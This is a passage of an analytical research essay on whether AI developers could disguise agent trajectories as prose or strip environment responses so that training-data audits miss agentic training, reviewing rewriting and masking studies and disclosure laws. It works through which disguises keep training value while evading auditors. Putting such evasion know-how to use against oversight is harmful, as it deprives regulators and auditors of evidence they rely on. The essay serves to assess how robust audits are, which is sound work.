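# Disguising agent trajectories as ordinary text, and whether training-data audits can catch it

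## Agent trajectories, training-data audits and what a disguise must achieve

An agent trajectory is the record of one episode in which an AI model acts in an environment. It lists the task, each action the model took and each response from the environment. Developers train models on these records to make them better agents. A training-data audit is an outside examination of the data a developer declares it trained a model on. An auditor who finds trajectories in that data has some evidence that the developer is building an agent. A developer who wants to hide this could disguise the trajectories, which means reworking them before training so that they pass for ordinary text but still make the model a better agent. Whether a disguise could work depends on what a model learns from a trajectory.

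### How a model learns from a trajectory

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To train it, a developer runs it over existing text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The aim is to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. If predicting the next line of a document takes some skill, such as French or arithmetic, training on enough documents of that kind tends to build the skill, even if none of them is labeled as a lesson. Agent trajectories disguised as ordinary text might therefore still teach a model agent skills.

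A trajectory can be text like any other. Write $x$ for the task, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, and $o_t$ for the observation, meaning whatever the environment returns after that action. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists tool outputs, terminal logs, screenshots and error messages among the observations. Everything the model has in front of it when it chooses its next action is the history:

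$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The policy, $p(a_t \mid h_t)$, is the probability the model assigns to each possible action given that history. Agentic skill is the ability to complete multi-step tasks by choosing actions based on observations, so it amounts to having a good policy over many steps.

Suppose a test of some date-parsing code is failing, and the task $x$ is to fix it. An agent might go about it like this:

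| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the project's files | Three file names, one of them the date parser |
| 2 | Read the date parser | Its code, which puts the month before the day |
| 3 | Run the failing test | An error: for 03/04/2026 the test expected 3 April and got 4 March |
| 4 | Edit the parser to put the day first | Confirmation that the file has changed |
| 5 | Rerun the test | The test passes |
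| 6 | Submit the fix | The episode ends |

Much of what a model can learn from this trajectory is in step 4. The parser's code is reasonable for an American program, and only the error message shows that this project's dates put the day first. A model trained to produce the edit from $h_4$, which includes the error, learns something about using error messages, but if it sees only the edit, it just learns that someone swapped the day and the month.

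Real trajectories are much longer. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) draws on 904 trajectories of software agents working on 790 task instances. The ones it analyses contain 45,587 tool calls, an average of at least fifty each. The agents declared a hypothesis at the start of each phase of work, and the median phase was 16 messages long. A developer disguising records this long has to carry over a lot of material, and has many chances to lose the connection between an observation and the action taken in response.

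If a developer trains on a trajectory of $T$ steps as plain text, every token counts towards the loss, and the log-probability of the whole splits in two:

$$\log p(a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The first sum covers the choice of actions, and the second covers predicting what the environment will do. Developers who want only the first apply a loss mask, which leaves some tokens visible to the model during training but does not train it to predict them. Masking the observations removes the second sum, but each $o_t$ stays in the histories of later steps, so the model still reads the error message before it learns the edit. Deleting the error message from the data is a much bigger change, because it also removes the message from $h_4$.

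General pre-training comes first and uses an enormous body of mostly ordinary text. Mid-training follows, a large stage that uses data the developer has chosen for a domain such as programming. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce chosen example outputs. A developer who wants to disguise agent trajectories would naturally put them in mid-training, because that stage takes in plain documents in bulk. The resulting skill may be latent, meaning that the model has learned a good deal about what to do after an error message but does not yet issue actions in the format that agent software expects. A small amount of openly agentic fine-tuning can turn latent skill into working agent behaviour. This step, called activation, can happen after the audit is over.

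Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces the attempts that succeed. The model generates these trajectories during training, and an audit of declared data covers them only if the declaration includes them.

### Why anyone would audit for trajectories

A rule that permits AI tools but not autonomous agents would allow a translation program or a model that calls a calculator when a user asks for a sum, but not a model that works through all six steps of the date-parsing task unsupervised. To enforce the rule, a regulator needs evidence of which kind of system a developer is building. The product on sale is poor evidence, because the same trained model can be used in a tool today and in an agent next month. Tests of the finished model help, but they can miss skills that nobody has yet activated.

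Training data is a separate line of evidence, and an auditor can in principle inspect it before the model exists. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) argue that controlling data can prevent a dangerous capability from developing, whereas limits on computing power restrict a developer's resources regardless of what the model learns, and evaluations come after training. One of their proposals, which is close to a training-data audit, would require developers and data vendors above some threshold to disclose their pre-training and fine-tuning datasets to a third-party evaluator. They are mainly concerned with dangers such as bioweapon design and cyberattacks, but the argument also applies fairly easily to agents.

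Hausenloy and colleagues concede that data is easy to obfuscate, that developers can generate synthetic data covertly, and that some capabilities may not trace back to particular training examples. Because of that last possibility, an audit that finds no trajectories in the training data does not prove that the model lacks agentic skill. Finding some does not prove that the developer wants an agent either, since the maker of a permitted tool has good reason to train on records of tool calls, and agents' logs on public websites can end up in anyone's web crawl. An auditor can still hope to find evidence of quantity and purpose, such as a hundred thousand long episodes in a corpus that supposedly serves a translation program.

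### What the law requires today

Neither of the two main disclosure laws, California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act, distinguishes tools from agents or routinely gives outside auditors access to the training data itself.

California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 1, 2026, requires the developer of a generative AI system to post on its website a "high-level summary" of its datasets covering twelve topics (*Civil Code section 3111*). Three of the topics are relevant to disguise. The developer must describe the types of data points, though for unlabelled data the "general characteristics" are enough. It must also state whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose, and whether it used synthetic data generation. A developer that turned agent trajectories into prose would have something to report under at least the second of these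 topics, but the statute doesn't specify how much detail it must give.

In Europe the public also gets a summary of the training data, on a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, but providers need not disclose the exact mix of sources. They report the size of their text data by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box covers one billion to ten trillion tokens. They also state whether they used synthetic data and, if so, give its modality and name or describe the models that generated it.

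In addition to summaries, the text of the EU AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. Most open-source models are exempt. The Act's *Annex XI* requires this documentation to cover the type and provenance of the data and how the provider obtained, selected and curated it. An inspector with this file would know far more than a member of the public, but would still be relying on the provider's own description.

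The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), filed by SpacexAI (formerly xAI), includes an update for Grok 4.6, whose additional training data included "anonymized Cursor workflow data". Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, so this data might consist of millions of agent trajectories or of human programmers' keystrokes, and a reader of the filing cannot tell which. Comparison with other companies' filings doesn't help much. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares eleven model entries and finds that Meta, OpenAI and xAI answer yes to all six categories of data source, including synthetic data. An open model with three billion parameters falls in the same size band for text as GPT-5.5. All the figures are self-reported and unaudited.

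In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger bill in the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. It would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's hostile account, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, provides for monitoring of frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" but lists no audit of training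 data. A ban based on a system's capabilities would still make evidence about its training valuable, and prison terms of up to 20 years would give developers a serious motive to hide that evidence. That motive is weak under present law, which lets developers train agents openly.

### The argument over disclosure

The most useful criticism of the existing summaries is Orr's (2026) *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. Orr notes that early filings are vague, but his main objection would apply even to detailed ones. A list of what went into a dataset does not explain why the developer included it, or how they collected, filtered and changed it. Developers improvise and revise as they build datasets, then document the work as a tidy, linear process that leaves out the decisions that mattered.

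Orr is writing about copyright, privacy and bias, but his objection applies even more strongly to disguised trajectories, because a disguise consists of a processing step and a reason for taking it. Suppose a developer retells a million coding episodes as tutorials and then reports that its corpus contains programming tutorials. The report is accurate, but it omits what an auditor would want to know, which is that the developer made the tutorials from coding episodes, and why.

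Defenders of AB 2013 make a more modest claim for it. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to an ingredient label, a basic fact about a product that millions of people use. They point out that outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because they could inspect it. This is a powerful argument for opening datasets to inspection, but AB 2013 does not do that. Researchers and two AI policy groups told a federal appeals court that undisclosed data can hide problems such as benchmark contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training set. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises their brief. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* adds that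 the companies building these systems should not also decide what the public gets to know about them.

The case before that court is xAI's challenge to the law, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out both sides. xAI argues that California is compelling it to speak and that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. The state replies that the summaries are factual product disclosures and that xAI has identified no specific trade secret it would have to publish. In March, a district judge refused to temporarily block the law. The appeals court heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28, so the duty to disclose remains in effect. A confidential audit would raise less concern about rivals than a public web page, though a developer would still have to trust the auditor.

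Orr's argument is stronger for someone looking for disguised trajectories, except that a summary does put the developer on record. A developer that has disguised its data and must state whether and why it modified its datasets has to leave something out or say something misleading. An investigator who later obtains internal files can compare them with that statement.

### The two conditions

A developer that wants to conceal agent trajectories controls nearly everything before the audit. It decides which trajectories to collect, how to rework them, how much ordinary text to mix in, at which stage to train on the result and which loss mask to use. It also writes the declaration. The auditor sees some or all of the declared data, the accompanying documents and perhaps the finished model. With enough computing power, the auditor can also train its own test model on a sample of the declared data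 to measure what a model learns from it. For comparison, the auditor needs a control corpus of data known to contain no disguised trajectories. It can also ask for provenance records, which are evidence of where a piece of data came from and what anyone did to it.

The auditor does not normally see the original trajectories and cannot assume that the declared data is the data that trained the model. Proof-of-training-data protocols aim to let the auditor verify this. Without such verification, a developer does not need a disguise, because it can leave the trajectories out of the declaration.

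Let $D$ be ordinary data, $R$ a set of trajectories and $g$ the disguise. The developer trains on $D$ together with $g(R)$. The disguise succeeds if it meets two conditions.

1. **The data still teaches agentic skill.** A model trained on $D$ and $g(R)$ completes more multi-step tasks than the same model trained on $D$ alone, after the same activation in both cases. The last clause matters, since activation teaches something by itself, and a developer could otherwise credit the disguised data with skill that came from the open data.
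2. **The audit does not flag it.** The auditor flags $D$ with $g(R)$ hardly more often than it flags the control corpus. The comparison is necessary because an auditor who flags everything will catch every disguise and be of no use to anyone.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Raw trajectories keep all their training value, and an empty file contains nothing for an auditor to detect. Meeting both is hard because the features that make a trajectory easy to spot overlap with the ones that make it instructive. For example, an error message in step 3 helps an auditor recognize the trajectory, but it also explains why the agent took step 4. Both conditions are matters of degree. A developer whose disguise keeps only half the training value might make up the loss with twice the data, but that gives the auditor twice as much to find. The conflict is sharpest when the auditor trains a test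 model, because the auditor is then measuring the same skill the developer wants to preserve.

### Reformatting and concealment

Developers have honest reasons to change the form of their trajectories. One may retell the date-parsing episode as a short tutorial because the rest of its mid-training corpus is prose. Another may cut the terminal output because long logs are expensive to train on. A third might do either to get past an audit, and the resulting text could be identical, in which case an auditor could not tell from the text alone which developer was dishonest.

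The evidence that distinguishes concealment from ordinary rewriting lies outside the data. It includes the instructions to whoever did the rewriting, the internal messages about why, and whether the developer kept the originals and declared the change. By reading the text or training a test model, an auditor may be able to show that the data derives from trajectories or that it teaches agentic skill, but showing concealment requires the provenance record. Whether there was concealment might not matter much under a flat ban on agents, since the skill is there either way, but it matters a great deal for blame and therefore for penalties.

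The European Commission does not count the use of AI models "to clean or enrich data" as synthetic data, which leaves developers some room to argue that rewritten trajectories are enrichment. That would stretch the exception, because the Commission's examples, such as written descriptions of images, are far from retelling an entire episode. Still, a developer could make the claim in good faith, and the wording would be the same if the claim were made in bad faith.

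### What kind of evidence there is

The most direct experiment would be to disguise a set of trajectories, train a model on them, and give the data to an auditor who does not know what it contains. A brief search of papers since June 2025 found no such experiment. The evidence on the first condition comes instead from research on how to train agents, where people rewrite, mask, split and re-encode trajectories to try to improve training or make it cheaper. Their results can indicate whether a model can still learn what the trajectories teach after a given change. But nobody in those studies was trying to fool an auditor, and a developer who was would probably accept a worse model in exchange for a disguise that is harder to detect.

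The closest work on the second condition concerns other kinds of hidden data. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) deals with copyright owners who suspect that a company trained a model on their texts. The standard test compares the model's loss on those texts with its loss on similar texts it was not trained on, because models tend to memorise their training data. If the company trains on a rewritten version, the two sets of losses can no longer be told apart, so rewriting can hide the use of a particular text. But a training-data auditor can see the training data and lacks the original text, while the copyright owner has the original and cannot see the training data. Memorised wording is also different from agentic skill.

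*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) comes closer to what an auditor actually does. In it, an AI agent audits a fine-tuning job and assigns it a risk level. The agent can read the dataset line by line, request a summary built from every part of it, and run a benchmark of harmful requests on the model, with the requests in cipher if necessary. It looks for fine-tuning that makes a model harmful, and a harmful answer is fairly easy to recognise once the auditor has elicited it. Agentic skill is harder to identify. No single step of the date-parsing episode is objectionable, and to find out whether a model could carry out all six, an auditor has to give it files to read and a test to run.

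## Rewriting trajectories as prose

The most obvious disguise is to tell the episode as a story. A developer could have a language model turn each trajectory into a readable account and put the accounts in the mid-training corpus beside other writing about programming. The date-parsing episode might come out like this:

> A test of our date code was failing, so I looked through the project and opened the parser. It put the month before the day, which seemed fine. But when I ran the test, 03/04/2026 came out as 4 March, and the test expected 3 April. This project writes the day first. I changed the order in the parser and ran the test again, and it passed.

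The prose version keeps the goal, the order of the steps, the reason for the edit and the result. It loses the exact commands, the verbatim code and error message, and the markers that separate the model's turns from the environment's. A loss mask is also harder to apply because actions and observations now appear in the same sentences.

In the account, the wrong date still appears before the edit that the model is trained to predict. A summary such as "The date test failed because the parser assumed American dates, and putting the day first fixed it" contains the main facts, but it gives the diagnosis without the evidence and omits the steps that led to it. A model could learn something about dates from that sentence, but very little about what to do when a test fails. Real trajectories are long, so a developer would be tempted to summarise them.

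The best available measure of how much training value is lost in a summary comes from research on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers. Several companies show customers only a summary of this working, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. On JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, it scored 27.6% after training on the answers alone and 1.6% after training on summaries followed by answers. It scored 43.7% after training with full-length working that the researchers had reconstructed using another model.

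The small model scored 28.3% before any of this training, so training on the summaries made it much worse. The summaries mostly describe what the teacher model is about to compute, and they may have taught the student to state a plan and then answer without doing the work. But adding the researchers' own summaries of traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, to the answers raised the score slightly, from 21.6% to 24.0%. The full traces raised it to 43.7%. These problems involve no environment, but a developer who cares about training value would be wise to retell every step.

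### How much of the lesson is in the interface

A prose retelling of a trajectory leaves out the agent's interface, the action names and call formats it has to use. This loss matters more if trajectories mainly teach a model to reproduce particular calls than if they mainly teach it what tools do and when to use them.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) by renaming the actions at test time. One version of each test replaced the names with synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and another used meaningless symbols. The tasks and the environment's behaviour stayed the same, and the prompt still described what each action did, so a model that relied on those descriptions should have scored about as well as it did with the original names.

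AgentLM-14b's score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 61.2 to 4.44 and 3.08. The model had been fine-tuned on trajectories from the same benchmark. Elsewhere in the study, trained agents kept sending "click" after the shop renamed the action "press", even though the environment listed the valid actions.

The WebShop results probably overstate the general effect. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers count among the models without trajectory training, also scored much lower there under one of the renamings, dropping from 36.2 to 1.25, so that version may have been harder. When the researchers offered the old and new names side by side, AgentLM-70b, whose WebShop score had also dropped sharply, used both about equally in WebShop. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, it favoured the old names by a factor of about ten.

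Experiments on AgentGym, another benchmark, give a better idea of what survives, because the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves and could test each model before and after. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B, averaged over the two renamings:

| Environment | Original names, before training | Original names, after | New names, before training | New names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 9.6 | 88.9 | 9.6 | 82.9 |
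| SciWorld (simulated science experiments) | 54.6 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 60.0 |
| ALFWorld | 50.5 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

Renaming removed less than a tenth of the training gain in WebShop and about two thirds of it in SciWorld. In ALFWorld, the trained model did worse than the untrained one once the names had changed. The effect of renaming can also change during training. When Gu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model for eight passes over the data, its score on a database task at first rose under the original names and fell under the new ones, and the gap narrowed only later.

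So part of what a trajectory teaches is the interface, which prose can't convey, and the rest may survive a retelling. Losing the interface might not matter much to a developer, since activation has to teach a call format anyway. But renaming is a far milder change than retelling. These models trained on complete trajectories, with verbatim observations and clear turns, and only the test differed. The results therefore suggest a rough minimum for how much prose loses, but not how much it keeps.

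### How rewriting changes what a text teaches

A retelling also changes the wording, and often the order, of the agent's written reasoning. Much of the research on this comes from people who want to prevent distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). They want to publish reasoning traces that customers can read but competitors can't usefully train on.

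In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite another's worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while keeping the final answers intact. They tested candidate rewriting instructions on small student models and kept the one that lowered their performance most. Llama-3.2-3B then scored 57.7% after training on the original traces, 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones and 5.2% after training on bare answers. The rewritten text was still readable. On a harder set of problems, a model judge rated such rewrites 3.83 out of 5 for quality, against 4.01 for the originals.

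Readable text can therefore lose nearly all of its teaching value. Rewriting may not usually have this effect, because the researchers selected the instruction for the damage it did. The instruction called for dense, formal language, but that style alone seems harmless, because students scored within 3% of those trained on the original traces when the teacher wrote in a similar style from the start. Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the second pass, in which the rewriter degrades sound reasoning, though it isn't clear exactly which changes are responsible. A smaller rewriter did less harm, and the student scored 30.2%. Paraphrasing the degraded traces with ordinary software made them even less useful for training, which the researchers attribute to further loss of structure.

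A retelling is more likely to resemble the gentler rewrites tested in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025). Ding, Cui and colleagues removed self-talk, such as "hmm" and "wait", and moved intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supported them. Most participants in a small survey found the result about as informative as the original, but student models learned less from it. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 46.88% instead of 54.17% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and average scores for students of various sizes fell by about 6 to 12 points.

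Their explanation for the effect of self-talk starts with how strongly each token changes the model during training. The loss depends on the raw scores that the model gives every token in its vocabulary. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $p_y$ that of the token that actually came next, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to those scores is:

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

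This is close to zero when the model already gives the token a high probability, and large when it gives a different token a high probability. Words like "hmm" and "wait" remained less probable than average throughout training, so they had an outsized influence on the student even though they mean almost nothing to a human reader.

For trajectories, the change of order looks like the bigger danger. Tutorials often open with the answer, for example that the parser had swapped the day and month, and then explain how it was found. A model trained on such a text has to predict the diagnosis before it has seen any evidence, which is also why summaries teach poorly. It is hard to say how much of the loss comes from order, because the main results of Ding and colleagues combine both changes.

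More data didn't make up for the loss either, so a developer can't count on volume to offset a lossy disguise. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.60 after training on 114,000 reformulated traces, compared with 49.93 after training on 17,000 original traces from a different collection.

Training on other rewrites works as well as training on the originals, or better. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) used 5,000 training examples from real coding trajectories of Anthropic's Fable 5. Wang kept the context and answers but replaced Fable 5's reasoning, using a model trained to write in the style of Qwen models, the family the student model belonged to. The student's score rose from 64.63% to 68.29% on HumanEval+ and from 52.38% to 59.52% on MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems.

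I would not put much weight on the size of that improvement.

 

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the gain on HumanEval+ is only six problems out of 164. The score of the student trained on Fable 5's own reasoning also fell from 66.46% to 33.54% during training, then rose again. It is safer to conclude that the substitute reasoning was no worse. Both tests consist of self-contained problems, so they don't measure whether the student became a better agent.

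Zhang and colleagues' reconstructed traces also came close to the originals on some tests. After training on reconstructions of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, their Qwen student scored 74.4% on the MATH500 benchmark, against 72.2% with the real traces. But it had scored 71.2% before any of this training, so it had little to gain. On JEEBench, where it had more to learn, it scored 37.1% with the reconstructions and 43.7% with the real traces. Coding results were weak with both kinds of trace, and when Wang applied the same reconstruction method to coding data, the student scored 3.66% on HumanEval+.

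Zhang and colleagues suggest that reconstructions sometimes do better because they leave out dead ends. This need not conflict with the finding that removing "hmm" and "wait" does harm, since their published example of a reconstruction is full of such words and still reaches its conclusion through reasoning. Leaving out dead ends may be fine in a maths solution, but it is riskier in an agent's record because recovering from a failed step is a large part of what an agent has to learn.

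In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) help explain these mixed results by distinguishing what a trace contains from how easily a particular student can learn from it. They had another model revise the student's own attempts at questions that require combining several facts, then favoured the versions that best helped an untrained copy of the student reach the right answer. On the MuSiQue benchmark, Qwen3-8B got 58.4% of answers exactly right after training on the selected traces, compared with 42.6% for its original traces and 56.2% for answers alone. On a related benchmark it had not trained on, the figures were 68.6%, 52.1% and 47.9%. Some of the improvement may come from other parts of the training, such as extra weight on the final answer. Still, careful rewriting can evidently make a text more useful for training, and the benefit was largest on unfamiliar questions, where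 an agent would need it.

All these experiments rewrite only the reasoning. Even Wang, whose data included tool calls and responses, left those unchanged, whereas retelling a trajectory as prose changes them too.

### AgentFounder

The closest thing to an agent trained on documents is AgentFounder, a model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab that searches the web to answer difficult questions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mid-trained it on up to 315 billion tokens of data that they could produce without running any tools.

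Some of this data started as static text, including web pages, Wikipedia and old search results. The developers broke the text into facts, grouped them by the person, place or thing they concerned, and had a model write questions that combined several facts. For example, three news items connected with Paris became a roundabout question about aircraft orders at the Paris Air Show, to which the answer was Riyadh Air. A model then wrote a plan for answering each question and the first tool call it would make, but the developers did not execute the calls. Filtering raised the share of correct examples from 50% to 82%. In another set of examples, a model reasoned from the relevant facts to the answer.

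The rest started as trajectories discarded during earlier training. For each step, a model wrote other actions the agent could have taken, and the developers shuffled these with the real one. The finished document shows the options at each step, the agent's choice and the tool's real response. It ends with a verdict on whether the agent's answer was correct.

The developers fine-tuned both the mid-trained model and the ordinary Qwen base model on the same openly agentic data, so activation alone can't explain the difference. They repeated the comparison with three fine-tuning sets, and each time mid-training raised the average over four benchmarks by about 6 points. In a separate test of scale, the full 315 billion tokens raised the average score by 8 points, with 3.8 of those points coming from the first 15 billion tokens. Pre-training corpora can contain trillions of tokens, so an auditor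 might be looking for well under 1% of the data.

A smaller experiment with 50 billion tokens compared the two sources. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, and GAIA covers a broader range of assistant tasks.

| Mid-training data | BrowseComp | BrowseComp in Chinese | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 29.8 | 67.0 |
| Made from static text | 31.4 | 37.0 | 72.8 |
| Made from static text and discarded trajectories | 31.4 | 40.1 | 69.9 |

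The data made from static text clearly helped. The reworked trajectories had little effect distinguishable from noise, and the drop on GAIA was only three questions out of 103. They may help more at full length, since the single-stage training used here could cut long documents short. In another comparison, adding a second stage that could fit long documents raised all three scores by about 3 to 4 points.

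AgentFounder is good evidence that training on text that never recorded an agent at work can help improve an agent. It is weaker evidence that trajectories can be disguised as prose, because the planning examples contain explicit tool calls and the reworked trajectories keep the tools' real responses. An auditor who read either would quickly see their purpose. Performance also depended a lot on the later fine-tuning. On BrowseComp, the same mid-trained model scored 31.4 with one fine-tuning set and 39.9 with another.

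### From describing a procedure to carrying it out

A model trained on retellings has learned to continue stories about agents, but it would still have to act as an agent itself. Nobody appears to have tested whether activation is enough to make it do that.

Developers seem to expect some transfer, judging by how they build agents. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an open agent model called ROME, describes two tiers of training data. The basic tier, built largely from code and project records such as pull requests, is meant to develop understanding and planning "without relying on explicit tool-use traces". The agentic tier adds tasks in working environments, with real feedback, to strengthen execution and adaptation. This division is a design choice and doesn't show that transfer occurs, but it seems sensible. A retelling of the date-parsing episode can convey why running the test was a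 good idea, but it is less likely to teach the exact command, and one wrong argument can make a call fail.

Other researchers close the gap by turning descriptions into trajectories before training. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) converts ordinary documents that contain multi-step workflows into formal tool definitions and complete trajectories, with user requests, tool calls and observations. *ASTRA* (2026) describes GEM, an approach of this kind, as a scalable source of data that also improves generalisation across domains. Since this approach trains on converted text, its success doesn't show that a model could learn the same skills from the original documents.

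Ordinary writing is full of usable procedures. Tutorials, bug reports and accounts of fixing broken programs all record goals, steps and results, and a normal web corpus already contains a great many of them. To be useful, a developer's prose retellings of trajectories would have to teach a model something beyond what it learns from these documents. An auditor would have to distinguish the retellings from millions of genuine documents with the same structure.

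## Removing the environment's responses

A prose retelling keeps the environment's responses and works them into sentences. A developer could instead remove those responses and leave the agent's side of the episode unchanged. Terminal logs, error messages and search results are bulky, and they look less like human writing than anything else in a trajectory. In the date-parsing episode, though, the error message at step 3 also explains the edit at step 4.

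Researchers use similar words for operations with very different effects. This is what each one does to that error message:

| Operation | What the model reads in training | What an auditor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Masking it from the loss | The real message, without training to predict it | The real message |
| Deleting it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Replacing it | An invented message | The invented message |

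Masking hides nothing from someone who reads the data. It may help an auditor, because the developer has to record which tokens came from the environment, and an auditor who obtains that record along with the data has every observation labelled.

### Masking the environment's text

Masking observations is normal practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends training on the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and masking tool results and retrieved passages. *WebDancer* (2025), which describes a web-search agent, masks observations to keep outside feedback from interfering with learning. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, add that without masking, a student model might overfit to the environment's text.

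Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested whether the mask helps. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 trajectories of an agent working in a computer terminal. About 45% of the tokens were observations, and every model read all of them. The loss was:

$$L_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in A} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in O} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|A| + \lambda |O|}$$

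Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, $A$ is the set of action tokens, $O$ is the set of observation tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight on predicting observations. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the usual mask, and setting it to 1 removes the mask. The researchers then trained the models further by reinforcement learning on about 2,400 other tasks. These are the percentages of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks:

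| Model and number of attempts | Fine-tuned with mask | Fine-tuned without mask | With mask, after reinforcement learning | Without mask, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one attempt | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, at least once in 16 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, one attempt | 9.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, at least once in 16 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

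The mask made little difference after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the smaller unmasked model was ahead on both measures, while the larger unmasked model did worse on a single attempt and better over 16. The larger model's advantage over 16 attempts was three tasks, and the published error margins cover repeated attempts by the same model, not repeated training. The advantage may still be real, because the larger model's score over eight attempts rose steadily, from 21.0% to 23.6%, as the researchers increased $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. On 225 code-editing tasks unlike the training data, the unmasked models did better on single attempts after reinforcement learning, scoring 13.9% against 9.7% at the smaller size and 14.2% against 12.7% at the larger.

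Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on actions gets worse at predicting what its commands will do. After training, their masked model predicted terminal output less accurately than the original Qwen model. But learning to predict output doesn't replace learning to act, since models that finished their fine-tuning on observations alone solved no tasks.

A developer who hides trajectories in mid-training by retelling episodes as prose will find it hard to apply a mask. This evidence suggests that training without one does little harm, and it may help if reinforcement learning follows.

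### Masking the commands that inspect

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect from what they call observation masking. It cut Qwen3-32B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.6% to 13.8%, and Qwen3-8B's from 10.5% to 3.8%. These figures measure something other than the effect of removing the environment's responses.

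Yang and colleagues use "observation" to mean the agent's act of looking, such as a command that lists a folder or prints a file. They masked the turns that contained only such commands, which would be steps 1 and 2 in the date-parsing episode. These turns and the terminal output that followed them stayed in the training text, so the model could still read everything. It lost only the training to issue the commands in the masked turns.

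The smaller model had scored 2.5% before this training, so the mask removed most of its gain. Some of the drop probably comes from training on less, since the mask left an average of 4.4 of 7.3 turns. A gentler experiment on the larger model kept the number of masked turns constant. Masking a random selection of inspection turns gave 19.1%. Masking turns that inspected a file or folder the agent later acted on gave 17.2% in the paper's table and 17.6% in its text. Masking other inspection turns gave 19.7%.

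Those differences are small, but a comparison of teachers supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 solved far more Terminal-Bench tasks than DeepSeek-V3.2, yet Qwen3-32B learned less from Opus's trajectories, scoring 15.4% after training on them. Opus tended to act without looking first. When the researchers told it to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before changing anything, Qwen3-32B scored 19.5% after training on the new trajectories.

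An inspection command looks pointless once its output is deleted, so a developer tidying up the text would be tempted to cut the command too. That would remove a step that was worth training on even when the model could read the output anyway.

### Why deletion should hurt

Write $b_t = (x, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$ for what remains of the history $h_t$ once the developer has deleted the observations, and $o_{<t}$ for the observations that have gone. The original agent chose its action from $p(a_t \mid b_t, o_{<t})$. A model that sees only $b_t$ can at best learn the average of that policy over everything the environment might have returned:

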